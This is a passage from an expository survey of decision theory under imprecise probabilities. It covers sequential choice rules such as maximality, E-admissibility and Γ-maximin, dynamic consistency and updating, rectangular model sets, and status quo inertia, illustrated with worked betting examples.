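Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho (2010), in *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences*, adapt a tree of Seidenfeld's that shows the same problem. The agent can pay 0.4 to choose immediately between a safe option, which leaves it with exactly 0 after the fee, and two bets, each of which leaves it with an expected 0.1 under every model. It can instead pay 0.35, make an observation and then choose. Whatever it observes, Γ-maximin then picks the safe option, even though the agent would initially prefer a different plan for choosing after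 the observation. Waiting is therefore worth only about 0.05, so the agent pays the higher fee to bet without the observation.

E-admissibility never requires an agent to refuse free information. I. J. Good's theorem applies to each model separately, so under any given model, learning first and then choosing well is at least as good as choosing immediately. Some permissible plan therefore always includes learning.

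If the agent compares whole plans, all three rules forbid paying to avoid information. Suppose a plan is to pay a fee and then choose f without learning. The agent could instead learn for free and choose f whatever it learns, which is better by exactly the fee under every model. Paying only makes sense if the agent expects, or can't rule out, that it will respond to the information in a way it now dislikes.

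Molinari's *Trust the Evidence* (2023) shows that this possibility is enough to make paying to avoid learning permissible under a sequential version of maximality. In his example, an agent can bet on a fair coin, winning $100 on heads and losing $90 on tails. If it first makes a certain observation, its probability of heads will dilate from 1/2 to the open interval (0, 1), and it may then decline the bet. Paying a small fee to bet now is worse than learning and betting but better than learning and declining, so the rule permits both paying and learning. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele proved that free learning is always permissible under a sequential version of maximality, even if it isn't required.

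Molinari also suggests valuing evidence differently, by treating one's better-informed self as an expert. He proves that agents with several models always do this, even when a rule for sequential choice lets them pay to avoid information.

### How hard the comparison is

Comparing whole plans quickly becomes impractical as decision trees grow. An agent that makes one of 20 different observations, and has two options after each, has over a million (2²⁰) plans. An agent that works backwards can discard many partial plans early. Kikuti and colleagues assume that the agent considers only what lies ahead at each node, partly because they think an agent with limited resources can't optimise over all its plans at the start. They also argue that a resolute agent's choices don't reveal any clear local preferences.

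They develop algorithms for six rules, including the three discussed here. For a single choice, linear programming is enough if linear constraints define the model set. To test whether f is E-admissible, the agent looks for one π in Π that satisfies

E_π(f) ≥ E_π(g) for every available g.

Under maximality, f is permissible unless some alternative g makes E_π(g) − E_π(f) positive under every model. But in a decision tree, even a few options at each node can produce a very large number of plans, especially if the rule discards few of them.

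Judgements of independence make the problem harder because they require multiplying unknown probabilities. Kikuti and colleagues use credal networks, which are graphs of linked variables whose probabilities the agent knows only to lie within certain sets. Finding the highest or lowest probability of a single variable in such a network is in general NP^PP-complete, which is thought to be far harder than NP. If the graph has a simple enough structure, the problem falls within NP, which still contains problems with no known fast solution.

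Interval dominance takes less computation than maximality, and Huntley and Troffaes prove that backward induction using interval dominance never discards a plan that maximality would permit. The agent can therefore use this procedure to shorten the list of plans before making the comparisons that maximality requires.

### Different models for different choices

The sale at 31 suggests that an agent shouldn't make a combination of choices that no single model supports. Bradley (2019), in *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories*, argues that this rule would also forbid a pattern of choices that many people find reasonable.

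An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a marble, puts it back and draws again. The agent first chooses between a bet that the first marble is red and a bet that it's blue. Before seeing the result, it chooses between a bet that the second marble isn't blue and a bet that it isn't red. Each bet pays 1 if it wins. An agent that dislikes ambiguity would bet on red and then on not red, because these bets have known probabilities of winning, 1/3 and 2/3.

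Let b be the probability of blue, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3.

| First bet | Second bet | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Not red | 1 |
| Red | Not blue | 4/3 − b |
| Blue | Not red | 2/3 + b |
| Blue | Not blue | 1 |

Betting on red and then on not blue is best if b is below 1/3, and betting on blue and then on not red is best if b is above 1/3. The ambiguity-averse choices are among the best only when b is 1/3, and then all four combinations are tied.

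Bradley uses this against rules that Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud proposed to stop agents from refusing two bets that together guarantee a profit. In Moss's theory, an agent identifies with one of its models and rarely changes it between choices made in quick succession. Rinard counts a combination of choices as definitely impermissible if no model permits it. Sud's agent avoids any act that belongs to an impermissible sequence if it has an alternative that doesn't. Each rule prevents the missed profit by requiring one model to support the whole sequence, but because of that requirement, none of them can explain a strict preference for the ambiguity-averse bets.

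Bradley anticipates an appeal to the tie at b = 1/3, so he adds another choice between the red bet and a blue bet with a slightly larger prize, 1 + ε. Someone who dislikes ambiguity would still choose red, but an agent relying on the tie would switch to blue.

Γ-maximin always recommends the ambiguity-averse bets, as long as ε is finite. Bradley still doesn't endorse it, partly because of its problems with free information and partly because it ranks every pair of options, even though one reason for using several models was to let agents suspend judgement.

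In the first two cases, maximality applied to whole plans distinguishes the reasonable pattern from the sure loss, although in each case different models support the separate choices. It permits betting on red and then on not red, since no single alternative in the table is better under every model. It forbids selling the ticket at both nodes, because keeping it is better under every model.

This doesn't extend to Bradley's third choice. The ambiguity-averse sequence of red, then not red, then red again has an expected value of 4/3. Choosing red, then not blue, then the improved blue bet has an expected value of 4/3 + εb, because the two bets involving blue hedge each other. If every model gives blue a positive probability b, maximality therefore forbids the ambiguity-averse sequence as a whole, even though it permits each choice separately. The sequence gives up a little expected value but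 doesn't produce a sure loss.

Bradley and Steele think a decision rule need only avoid forcing a sure loss on the agent, and may permit one. Maximality and E-admissibility meet that standard in the ticket tree, even when the agent applies them one choice at a time, because they never require it to sell. A naive Γ-maximin agent, however, has to sell no matter what it learns.

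## Learning between choices, 1993 to the present

In the ticket tree, a naive Γ-maximin agent abandons a good plan because of news it hears between buying and selling. An agent that follows the unanimity rule and updates model by model is safer because it never knows in advance that news will reverse one of its preferences, though it may know that news will remove one. It can still miss gains, depending partly on whether an offer comes before or after the news.

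### When every message favours the same option

The averaging argument that ruled out anticipated preference reversals works for any number of messages. Suppose exactly one of the messages E₁, …, Eₙ will arrive, and every model gives each of them a positive probability. Let f and g be any two options or plans. By the law of total expectation, under each model π,

E_π[f] − E_π[g] = Σᵢ π(Eᵢ) · (E_π[f | Eᵢ] − E_π[g | Eᵢ]).

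If the agent will prefer f to g after every message, every difference on the right-hand side is positive under every model. The left-hand side is then also positive under every model, so the agent already prefers f to g. An agent that prefers g today therefore can't be certain that it will prefer f tomorrow.

Suppose f and g pay the same unless one particular message E arrives. Every term on the right is then zero except the one for E, so the agent prefers f to g today if and only if it will prefer f to g after E. Economists define dynamic consistency as this two-way agreement.

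The definition also determines how the agent must update. Suppose h pays the same as f in the states where E is true and the same as g in all other states. The agent should prefer f to g after learning E exactly when it prefers h to g today, which is exactly when f has the higher expected value given E under every model. To have these preferences after learning E, the agent must condition every model on E. According to Faro and Lefort's *Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (2019), Bewley in 1987 and Epstein and Le Breton in 1993 discussed this equivalence as a kind of folk theorem.

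Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2008), in *Revealed ambiguity and its consequences*, prove a version for a wider class of agents, including agents that have complete preferences and like or dislike ambiguity. Part of such an agent's ranking doesn't depend on its attitude to ambiguity, and that part follows the unanimity rule. They show that if this part is dynamically consistent and the agent ignores payoffs in states it has ruled out, then this part must update model by model. Faro and Lefort derive the condition about ruled-out states from dynamic consistency. If f and g pay the same wherever E is true, the test above compares g with itself, so the agent must be indifferent between them after E.

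### Trades that depend on the news

Bewley's guarantee that accepted trades can't add up to a loss extends to an agent that learns between trades. Let e stand for a point at which an offer might arrive, including everything the agent has observed by then. Let tₑ be the payoff from the trade it makes there, or zero if it makes none. The agent's total gain T is the sum of these payoffs over the points it reaches, and for any finite number of points,

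E_π[T] = Σₑ π(e) · E_π[tₑ | e].

The agent accepts a trade only if the trade has a positive expected value under every updated model, so no term is negative. If the agent would trade at any point, at least one term is positive. The total then has a positive expected value under every model, so it can't be negative in every state.

This guarantee applies across all the observations the agent might make, but a particular sequence of them can still leave it worse off. Suppose the agent with two rain models holds A+, the plain rain ticket. A forecast that is right 90% of the time predicts dry weather, which lowers the probability of rain to between 0.04 and 0.25, so the agent swaps A+ for the dry ticket B. A later forecast, which is right 99% of the time and errs independently of the first, predicts rain. The probability of rain is now at least 0.78, so the agent swaps B for A, the rain ticket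 with a fee, and ends up 0.5 worse off than if it had kept A+. But an agent with a single probability could easily do the same, and both swaps were sensible when the agent made them.

The proof fails if the person making the offers knows more than the agent and the agent doesn't take this into account. Suppose a dealer knows tomorrow's weather. If it will rain, the dealer offers a dry ticket for 0.9, and if it will stay dry, a rain ticket for 0.9. Each ticket is worth at least 1 under both models, so the agent buys whichever the dealer offers and loses 0.9 in every state. Its mistake is to leave the offer out of e. An agent with a single probability of 1/2 for rain would also buy, so incompleteness doesn't cause the loss.

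The proof holds again if the agent treats each offer as evidence about what the dealer knows, which requires every model to specify how the dealer chooses what to offer. Suppose that in at least one model the dealer knows the weather. The ticket on offer is worthless under that model, so the unanimity rule gives the agent no reason to buy. One such model is enough to protect the agent, but it also makes the agent turn down the same offer from an honest dealer who doesn't know the weather.

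### A plan that every model favours and no message supports

The converse of the first result is false. A plan can be better under every model before the news even if there is no message after which it is better under every model.

In the earlier example of the coin and the drug, H means that the coin lands heads and U means that the drug works. U has a probability u between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent will learn whether H and U match, and can then pay 40 for a ticket that pays 100 if H is true.

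| Plan | Expected gain if u = 0.3 | Expected gain if u = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Never buy | 0 | 0 |
| Buy only if H and U match | −5 | 15 |
| Buy only if they differ | 15 | −5 |
| Buy either way | 10 | 10 |

Buying the ticket whichever message arrives is worth 10 under every model, so the agent prefers this plan to never buying. But either message dilates the probability of heads, and the ticket is then worth anything from 30 to 70, depending on the model. Buying is now worthwhile under some models but not others. If the agent's status quo is the money it holds, it declines whichever message it receives and forgoes the 10.

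This is compatible with dynamic consistency. Buying only if H and U match is worth between −5 and 15, so the agent had no preference for that part of the plan even before the news. The same is true of buying only if they differ. The agent prefers the whole plan only because the two parts hedge each other. Once a message arrives, one of the two parts is no longer possible.

The agent's buying price falls from 50 to 30 when the news arrives, so a seller who wants 40 has to make the offer before then. An agent that foresees it would refuse later will pay extra to buy early, just as it gave up 1 to swap its 45 in cash before the news.

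The inertial agent loses 10 under every model by hearing the news before the offer, because it would have bought the ticket without the news. Yet no model in the set gives the news a negative value for an agent that responds as that model recommends. If u is 0.7, the best response is to buy only after a match, which raises the expected gain from 10 to 15, so the news is worth 5. If u is between 0.4 and 0.6, the news is worth nothing, because buying is right after either message.

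As before, the agent can avoid this by treating its plan, here to buy either way, as the status quo, but only if it expects the offer. If the seller makes an unexpected offer after the news, the agent has no plan to follow, so it declines. That refusal is harder to criticise because the other half of the hedge can no longer happen.

Molinari discusses a principle called Value Reflection. Under this principle, if an agent trusts its better-informed future self, then conditional on that future self having a certain range of probabilities, the agent should have the same range today. An agent that knows its probability for heads will be imprecise tomorrow would therefore have to give up a probability of 1/2 today, even for a coin it knows to be fair. The philosopher Roger White showed that the principle conflicts with dilation, and some have taken this as an argument against imprecise probabilities.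 Molinari rejects the principle instead.

### Rectangular model sets

A well-known way to make Γ-maximin consistent over time has exactly this cost. Take the probabilities of the messages from one model π₀ in Π, and take the probabilities after each message from any model in Π, choosing a different one for each message if desired. This produces a combined model

π*(A) = Σᵢ π₀(Eᵢ) · πᵢ(A | Eᵢ).

Π is rectangular if it contains every model one can build this way. With several rounds of news, the condition applies at every round. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider introduced it in 2003 in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) explains their method of adding the combined models to any set to get the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Whether a set is rectangular depends on which messages the agent expects. In the games that the paper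 studies, one player's information can therefore constrain another player's beliefs. If a third player's beliefs about the first player must agree with the second player's, then the third player's beliefs must also be rectangular relative to what the second player will learn.

Γ-maximin needs the condition because the worst model after one message may differ from the worst model after another. In a rectangular set, some model combines the two, and so

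min over π of E_π[f] = min over π of Σᵢ π(Eᵢ) · (min over ρ of E_ρ[f | Eᵢ]),

where π and ρ both range over Π. An option with a higher minimum after every message then has a higher minimum today as well, so the agent gets the same answer whether it works backwards or compares whole plans.

The set in the coin example isn't rectangular. The ticket on heads has a minimum value of 30 both after a match, at u = 0.3, and after a mismatch, at u = 0.7. No single model gives both minimums, so the ticket is still worth 50 before the news. To make the set rectangular, the agent must add a model that uses u = 0.3 after a match and u = 0.7 after a mismatch. Under that model, the probability of heads is 0.3.

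| | Original set | Rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads before the news | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Expected gain from buying either way at 40 | 10 | −10 to 30 |
| Highest price a Γ-maximin agent pays before the news | 50 | 30 |
| Highest price it pays after the news | 30 | 30 |

With the larger set, the Γ-maximin agent never plans to buy at 40 and has no reason to pay to avoid the news. The unanimity rule doesn't need a rectangular set for dynamic consistency, and under that rule enlarging the set leaves the agent with fewer preferences. Buying either way loses 10 on one of the added models, so the agent no longer prefers that plan to never buying, and the conflict between the plan and the later choices disappears.

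### Unanimity first, caution second

Some economists combine the unanimity rule with Γ-maximin. Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues proposed in 2010 that a choice is objectively rational if the agent can convince others that it's right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince the agent that it's wrong. They represent objective preferences with the unanimity rule and subjective ones with Γ-maximin over the same models. They connect the two with a principle called default to certainty, which says that the agent takes a sure payoff over an uncertain option unless the uncertain option is at least as good under every model.

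Faro and Lefort add news to this theory. They assume that the agent's objective preferences before the news satisfy the usual axioms for the unanimity rule, and that its subjective preferences after learning that an event E is true are complete, transitive and continuous. Two further axioms connect these preferences. If the agent objectively finds one option at least as good as another today, and the two differ only where E is true, it must rank them the same way after learning E. It must also prefer a sure payoff to an option f after learning E, unless today it objectively accepts the deal that pays f if E is true and the sure payoff otherwise. They prove that the agent then updates model by model and applies Γ-maximin to the updated models.

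An agent like this can fall into the previous section's trap, buying a ticket for 40 and selling it for 31 whatever the news. Faro and Lefort accept such inconsistency. They argue that the agent's preferences are inherently incomplete and that it uses Γ-maximin only when it has to choose, so its subjective choices need not be dynamically consistent. But default to certainty is what makes the agent sell, and an agent that has to choose could also keep to its plan and avoid the loss of 9.

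Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2020), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, want the agent to be dynamically consistent while staying cautious. Their agent follows a group of experts, one for each model, and they ask which experts should be added to the group. The larger group must agree with the original about how likely the messages are and about preferences after each message, and it must not rank any options that the original left unranked. Among the groups that qualify, they choose the one that leaves the most options unranked, and they prove that this is the smallest rectangular set containing the original group. Relying on a single expert would also restore consistency, but they see no objective way to pick one.

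Slides by Bastianello and colleagues (2021) on the same work give a numerical example. The probability of red is 1/3, the probability of blue is between 1/6 and 1/2, and green takes up the rest. Option f pays 10 on red or green, and g pays 10 on blue or green. With payoffs measured in utility, f is worth between 5 and 8.3 and g is worth 6.7, so the unanimity rule can't rank them and Γ-maximin picks g. Now suppose the agent will learn whether the colour is green. If it is, both options pay 10. If it isn't, f is worth at least 4 but g may be worth as little as 3.3, so Γ-maximin switches to f.

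Enlarging the set resolves this in favour of f. The probability of red, which was exactly 1/3, now ranges from 0.2 to 0.56. This lowers the minimum for g to 4.4, so a Γ-maximin agent prefers f from the start. The agent also loses its unanimous preference for g over a sure 6. It had originally chosen g because the probability of winning was known, but under the enlarged set that probability is no longer known. Faro and Lefort mention that Epstein and Schneider themselves noted that rectangularity fails for a three-colour urn, and cite Marciano Siniscalchi's objection that the condition is too strict for many applications because it rules out ambiguity aversion.

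Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed another approach in 2007, in which the update depends on the message, the options that were available and the one the agent chose. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* characterises the dynamically consistent update rules for a broad class of ambiguity-averse preferences that includes Γ-maximin. An agent that follows these rules has no reason to abandon its original plan, but it has to keep track of options it can no longer take.

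### Rules that discard models

An agent might instead use new information to discard some of its models. Under the maximum-likelihood rule, it keeps only the models that gave the highest probability to what it observed, then conditions them on that observation. This can produce a sure loss.

*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) re-examines the three prisoners puzzle, which shows how an agent can lose money by updating only the model that best fits the evidence. One of three prisoners, A, B and C, will be paroled, each with probability 1/3. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will be executed. If A is to be paroled, the guard could name either, and A has no idea how he would choose. Suppose the guard names B. That answer was most likely if the guard would always have named B in that situation, and on that model A's chance of parole is now 1/2.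 By the same reasoning, it would be 1/2 if the guard had named C. So before asking, A would sell a ticket that pays 1 if he is paroled for 0.34, and after either answer he would buy it back for 0.49, a certain loss of 0.15. If he instead updates every model, his chance ranges from 0 to 1/2, so his models don't all favor buying the ticket back at 0.49 and he avoids the loss.

Beissner and Zierhut (2022), in *Dynamic Inconsistency and Inefficiency of Equilibrium under Knightian Uncertainty*, study how these updating rules affect markets. In their model, agents with Bewley's preferences plan how much to consume at each date in each state, and markets reopen whenever news arrives, whereas agents in Dana and Riedel's model settle their plans for all dates at the start. Beissner and Zierhut prove that, among rules that apply Bayes' rule to models from the original set, only updating model by model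 is dynamically consistent for every sequence of news.

Their example has four states and two agents, each of whom initially plans to consume one unit in every final state. Agent 1 gives states 2 and 3 a probability of 1/4 each but doesn't know how the remaining 1/2 divides between states 1 and 4. Agent 2 gives every state 1/4. Both agents then learn whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two.

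Suppose both agents learn that the state is 1 or 2, and both use the maximum-likelihood rule. Agent 1 now gives state 1 a probability of 2/3 and trades until it has about 1.26 units there and 0.8 in state 2. Prices change, so agent 2 also abandons its plan, although it has a single probability and its own preferences are consistent. After the other message, the same thing happens with state 4 in place of state 1 and state 3 in place of state 2. Agent 1 therefore ends up short in states 2 and 3, the two whose probabilities it knew. By their own original models, both agents would have been better off if agent 2 had given agent 1 a little more in those states in exchange for some consumption at the start.

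Inertia doesn't prevent this, because after the update agent 1 strictly prefers the new plan. Inertia does prevent it under model-by-model updating, because agent 1's range for state 1 is then 0 to 2/3 and its old plan is still best under one of its models, so it has no unanimous reason to trade. Beissner and Zierhut prove more generally that if all agents are dynamically consistent and treat their current plans as the status quo, every equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other feasible allocation would be better for everyone by their original preferences.

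They object that model-by-model updating can make known probabilities imprecise. For agent 1, the probability of state 2 goes from 1/4 to a range from 1/3 to 1. They define a condition, ambiguity containment, meant to exclude this, and prove that, except where the condition is trivial, only the maximum-likelihood rule satisfies it in general. So no rule can guarantee both containment and dynamic consistency. Even the maximum-likelihood rule doesn't always prevent dilation. In the coin example, every model gives a match a probability of 1/2, so the rule discards no models and the probability of heads still dilates.

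When a set is rectangular, three rules agree after every possible message: updating every model, updating only the most likely ones, and updating only the least likely ones. Beissner and Zierhut state both this and its converse, but the converse seems to be false, because the three rules also agree in the coin example, where the set isn't rectangular.

People differ in how they update. Beissner and Zierhut report an experiment by Kathleen Ngangoué in a simulated asset market, in which 54% of subjects behaved as model-by-model updating predicts and 35% as the maximum-likelihood rule predicts. In an earlier experiment with urns, the figures were about 55% and 29%.

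Averaging the models also removes the gaps. This is safe if the agent averages once and then updates the result by Bayes' rule, but not necessarily if it updates the models separately and averages them again after each message. With equal weights, the two rain models average to a probability of 1/2, which a wet forecast raises to 0.75. Updating the models separately gives 0.9 and 0.5, which average to 0.7. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) shows that when a group pools its members' probabilities, pooling and updating can give the same result in either order if the members agree beforehand on the probabilities of the facts they will learn. The rain models disagree on these probabilities, since one gives a wet forecast 0.625 and the other 0.375. An agent that averages after updating would pay 0.74 today for a ticket that pays 1 if the forecast is right, and sell it for 0.71 tomorrow whatever the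 forecast.

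## A status quo that moves with each trade, 2004 onwards

An agent can also leave its preferences incomplete and rely on inertia. Each thing it accepts becomes its new status quo. The trades it accepts can't add up to a loss, but what it ends up with can depend on the order of the offers.

### Whoever sets the order picks the outcome

Suppose the agent with two rain models holds nothing, worth (0, 0), and can hold only one ticket at a time. A dealer offers it the rain ticket, worth (3, 1), and then the dry ticket, worth (1, 3). The agent accepts the rain ticket, which is worth more than holding nothing under both models. It then refuses the dry ticket, because swapping would lose value under π₁. If the dealer offers the dry ticket first, the agent accepts it and then refuses the rain ticket, because swapping would lose value under π₂. An agent with a single probability of 0.6 for rain would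 end up with the rain ticket whichever was offered first.

Adding a third option, 1.6 in cash, gives the dealer more room.

| Order of offers | What the agent ends up with | Why it doesn't take the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Rain ticket, dry ticket, cash | Rain ticket | Both are worth less under π₁ |
| Dry ticket, cash, rain ticket | Dry ticket | Both are worth less under π₂ |
| Cash, rain ticket, dry ticket | Cash | The rain ticket is worth less under π₂, the dry ticket under π₁ |

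A single model justifies both refusals when the agent ends up with a ticket, but when it ends up with the cash, each refusal needs a different model, because the cash isn't best under any of them. E-admissibility would therefore forbid choosing the cash from the full menu, but the dealer can get the agent to take it by offering it first.

If an option on a fixed list of offers beats the agent's starting point, and nothing else on the list beats that option, the dealer can steer the agent to it by offering it first. If nothing on the list beats the starting point, the agent keeps what it has.

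### The limit on the dealer's power

The dealer can't leave the agent with something worse, under every model, than an offer it refused on the way. Suppose the agent holds h when it refuses g, and it finishes with k. Because it refused, there is at least one model π in Π with E_π(g) ≤ E_π(h). Every trade it accepts after that raises its expected value under every model, including π. Therefore

E_π(g) ≤ E_π(h) ≤ E_π(k),

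and g can't be better than k under every model. Anything the agent held for a while and then traded away is worse than k under every model. So the agent doesn't prefer anything it was offered to what it ends up with.

The proof assumes that the agent's beliefs stay fixed. If the agent refuses the rain ticket while holding the dry one, and a reliable forecast then predicts rain, the rain ticket may be better under every model. An agent with a single probability can be unlucky in the same way.

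The proof also covers only one refused offer at a time, not combinations of them, because each refusal may rest on a different model. If the agent could hold both tickets, it might refuse each at a price of 1.5 and miss a guaranteed profit of 1. It can also miss a better plan when it can hold only one. If it knew the dealer would offer the cash first, it could decline the cash and toss a fair coin to choose between the tickets. That plan is worth 2 under both models, 0.4 more than the cash, although neither ticket alone is worth more than the cash under both.

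### Mandler on changing and incomplete preferences

People often keep what they have even when they would have kept the alternative had they started with it. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, compares two explanations. Behavioural economists usually let a person's preferences change with what they own, in effect treating the same person with different possessions as several people. Mandler instead proposes that preferences stay the same but are incomplete.

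Suppose a person who owns the rain ticket A+ won't swap it for the dry ticket B, and wouldn't swap B for A+ if they owned B. If ownership changes preferences, they prefer whichever ticket they own. A forced swap from A+ to B would then leave them worse off by their preferences before the swap, but better off by their preferences after it. Mandler objects that letting preferences depend on ownership makes many properties of preferences untestable and makes it impossible to judge whether people's decisions leave them better or worse off. If the person's preferences are instead incomplete, they can't rank A+ against B, but A, the rain ticket with a fee, is worse than A+ whatever they own.

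The same behaviour looks inconsistent if we infer preferences from choices. The person takes A+ over A, keeps A when offered B, and keeps B when offered A+. If keeping an option shows that it is at least as good as the alternative, then A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A+, but A+ is strictly better than A. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, treats intransitive choices as compatible with rationality. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a Cambridge University Press book on economic decision-making, explains why the pattern is harmless. The choices are intransitive only because they depend on the status quo, and that dependence stops the person from trading A+ for B and then B for A.

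The chapter therefore separates preference from choice. A person's judgements about what is better for them should be transitive, but some options may remain unranked. Choices are complete because the person always ends up with something, and they needn't be transitive. On this view, standard theory is wrong to require both properties of the same thing.

This also gives an account of loss aversion that doesn't require losses to hurt more than gains please. An agent following the unanimity rule can delegate each trade to the model most pessimistic about it. It uses π₂ when buying a rain ticket and π₁ when selling one, so its buying price is 1 and its selling price is 3, although its view of the ticket never changes. The chapter calls this delegation "an optimization technique, not an impulsive reaction to losses".

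The chapter goes further and claims that an agent that accepts every offer it strictly prefers to its current holding never ends up with something worse than another trading strategy would have given it. The proof above supports this if the dealer makes the same offers whatever the agent holds. The claim fails if some offers are open only to agents that made an earlier trade. In the earlier example, an agent that holds A could reach A+ only by way of B, but it never does because it refuses to trade for B, which is the same refusal that protects an owner of A+ from ending up with A.

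### Tossing a coin at every gap

An agent that can't rank its options can pick one at random or deliberately select one, instead of relying on inertia. Danan's *Randomization vs. Selection* (2010) shows that systematically picking at random can lead to a money pump, and that deliberate selection avoids it.

Suppose the agent holds the rain ticket, and a dealer keeps offering to swap whichever ticket it holds for the other. Swapping to the dry ticket is free, and swapping back costs 0.5. The agent has no preference about any of these swaps, so it tosses a fair coin each time. Over 40 offers it makes about 20 swaps, and roughly half cost 0.5. On average it pays nearly 5 in fees, more than either ticket can pay out.

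Danan finds that randomising between options never leaves the agent worse off when it is indifferent between them. If the two tickets had the same expected value under every model, the agent would strictly prefer keeping its ticket to paying 0.5 for a swap, so the coin would never decide a swap that cost money. Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, uses trade to tell ties from gaps. Trading freely across gaps can leave an agent worse off, whereas trading freely among options it is indifferent between never does. Mandler adds that a one-shot choice can't reveal the difference.

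Keeping the status quo is one deliberate way to choose when the models disagree. The agent could instead always follow π₁. It would then trade the dry ticket for the rain ticket, so it would finish with the rain ticket whatever order the dealer chose. But it would be acting as though it had only one model, and it has no better reason to use π₁ than π₂. Keeping the status quo doesn't require the agent to favour a model, but whoever makes the first acceptable offer determines the result.

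### Choosing from a menu with a status quo

The dealer's power depends on making offers one at a time. Masatlioglu and Ok (2005), in *Rational choice with status quo bias*, study choices from a menu in which one option may be the status quo. They start from choices rather than preferences and derive two nested models that include standard choice theory as a special case. If there is no status quo, the agent takes the option with the highest utility. Otherwise, it considers only the options that are better than the status quo by every criterion and takes the one with the highest utility. If there are no such options, it keeps the status quo.

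For the rain agent, the criteria could be expected value under π₁ and under π₂, and utility could be the average of the two. If the agent has no status quo and can choose between the two tickets and 1.6 in cash, it takes a ticket, because each ticket has an average of 2. If it already holds the cash, it keeps the cash because neither ticket beats it under both models, even though the menu and the agent's values haven't changed. If its status quo is holding nothing, all three options beat that, so it again takes a ticket. The dealer can get it to end up with the cash only by hiding the tickets until it has accepted the cash.

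In a series of choices, the status quo has to change along the way. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) make choice depend on the menu and a reference option within it. They focus on abstract choice problems, but mention that each stage in a series of choices could have its own reference option. When offers come one at a time, the reference option is whatever the agent currently holds, and the agent goes through the offers in order, as if choosing from a list.

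An observer who knows that an agent chooses this way can recover its preferences from two-item lists. If the agent moves from the first item to the second, it prefers the second. If it keeps the first item in either order, it has no preference between the two. The observer learns less from longer lists. If an agent sees the cash, the rain ticket and the dry ticket, and ends up with the cash, the observer can't conclude that it prefers the cash to either ticket, or tell whether it would have kept a ticket if that had come first.

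Keeping the status quo also differs from putting off a decision. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, gives the example of a consumer choosing between two insurance policies. If she is uninsured and can't decide, she may choose neither and stay uninsured, which is deferral. If she already holds one of the policies and keeps it, that may be status quo bias. The difference matters when both policies are better than no insurance under every model. An uninsured consumer who follows Bewley's rule will then take one of them rather than defer, even though she can't rank them against each other.

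### Bewley's photograph

In his 1986 paper, Bewley proposed a laboratory test of inertia. The experimenter shows participants a photograph of someone whose age they don't know and offers them a series of lotteries that pay according to that person's age. Once participants accept a lottery, the experimenter offers each new one as an alternative to the one they hold. At the end, the experimenter reveals the age and pays out the last lottery they accepted. Some payoffs must be negative, and the stakes should be large enough to interest participants but small enough for utility to be roughly proportional to money.

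Bewley also specified that the offers shouldn't depend on earlier choices and that the participants should know this. The claim in *Introduction* that no other trading strategy would have given the agent something better also requires offers that don't depend on earlier choices.

If people follow the loose version of inertia, there must be a set of models under which every lottery they accept is at least as valuable as the one before it. Someone who traded A+ for B and then B for A would violate this condition, because the two trades together lose 0.5 in every state. But someone with a single probability who takes whatever looks better would satisfy the condition too, so acceptances alone can't show that a person's preferences are incomplete.

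The strict version, in which only surprising offers count as new, is harder to test because participants in such an experiment expect more offers. Bewley thought that their behaviour would then largely match Γ-maximin, and that only irregular or indeterminate choices would favour his theory. Daniel Ellsberg's experiments on ambiguity don't help to test the theory either, because they asked people to choose between options that it leaves unranked. Bewley also suggested comparing the price that people at risk of losing their jobs would pay for insurance against job loss with the price that people not at risk would accept to provide it. He warned that this kind of experiment would be "fraught with ambiguities".

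Refusals are more informative if people start with different tickets. Suppose an experimenter randomly gives half the participants the rain ticket and half the dry ticket, then offers everyone the other ticket plus 0.1. A person who has a single probability for rain and cares only about expected payoffs would refuse with at most one of the two tickets, because the expected gains from the two swaps add up to 0.2 and so cannot both be negative. If 70% of each group refused, then, leaving aside sampling error, at least 40% of people would refuse whichever ticket they started with.

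### Indecision, indifference and hedging in the laboratory

Refusing to trade from both starting points shows inertia but not its cause. In 1988, William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser, among the first to document status quo bias, gave people hypothetical decisions in a neutral version and in a version that described one option as the status quo. People chose an option more often when it was the status quo. They could have been unable to rank the options, but they could also have feared regretting a change, or ownership could have changed what they wanted.

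Experiments that let people avoid choosing test indecision more directly. *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, by Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, reports two experiments with real goods in which some participants had to choose and others could pay a small cost to defer. Those who could defer generally made more consistent choices than those who had to choose. Their choices and deferrals also fit standard rational choice less well than a model in which people have incomplete preferences and choose an option only if it is better than the rest. The cost helps to rule out indifference, because someone who is equally happy with two goods has no reason to pay to avoid picking one.

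Indifference is also an unlikely explanation on theoretical grounds. *Introduction* describes a couple choosing a film, who each claim to be indifferent and ask the other to decide. Under the usual assumptions about consumers, exact indifference between two options is rare, because a slight improvement to either one would break the tie. More likely, the couple can't rank the films. But an experiment that always records a single choice can't distinguish indifference or an inability to rank from a mild preference. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) shows that this can matter for groups too. If members of a community are indifferent between planting trees and building a playground, and a survey treats their single answers as strict preferences, a majority vote may pick one outcome even though another would make some people better off and nobody worse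 off.

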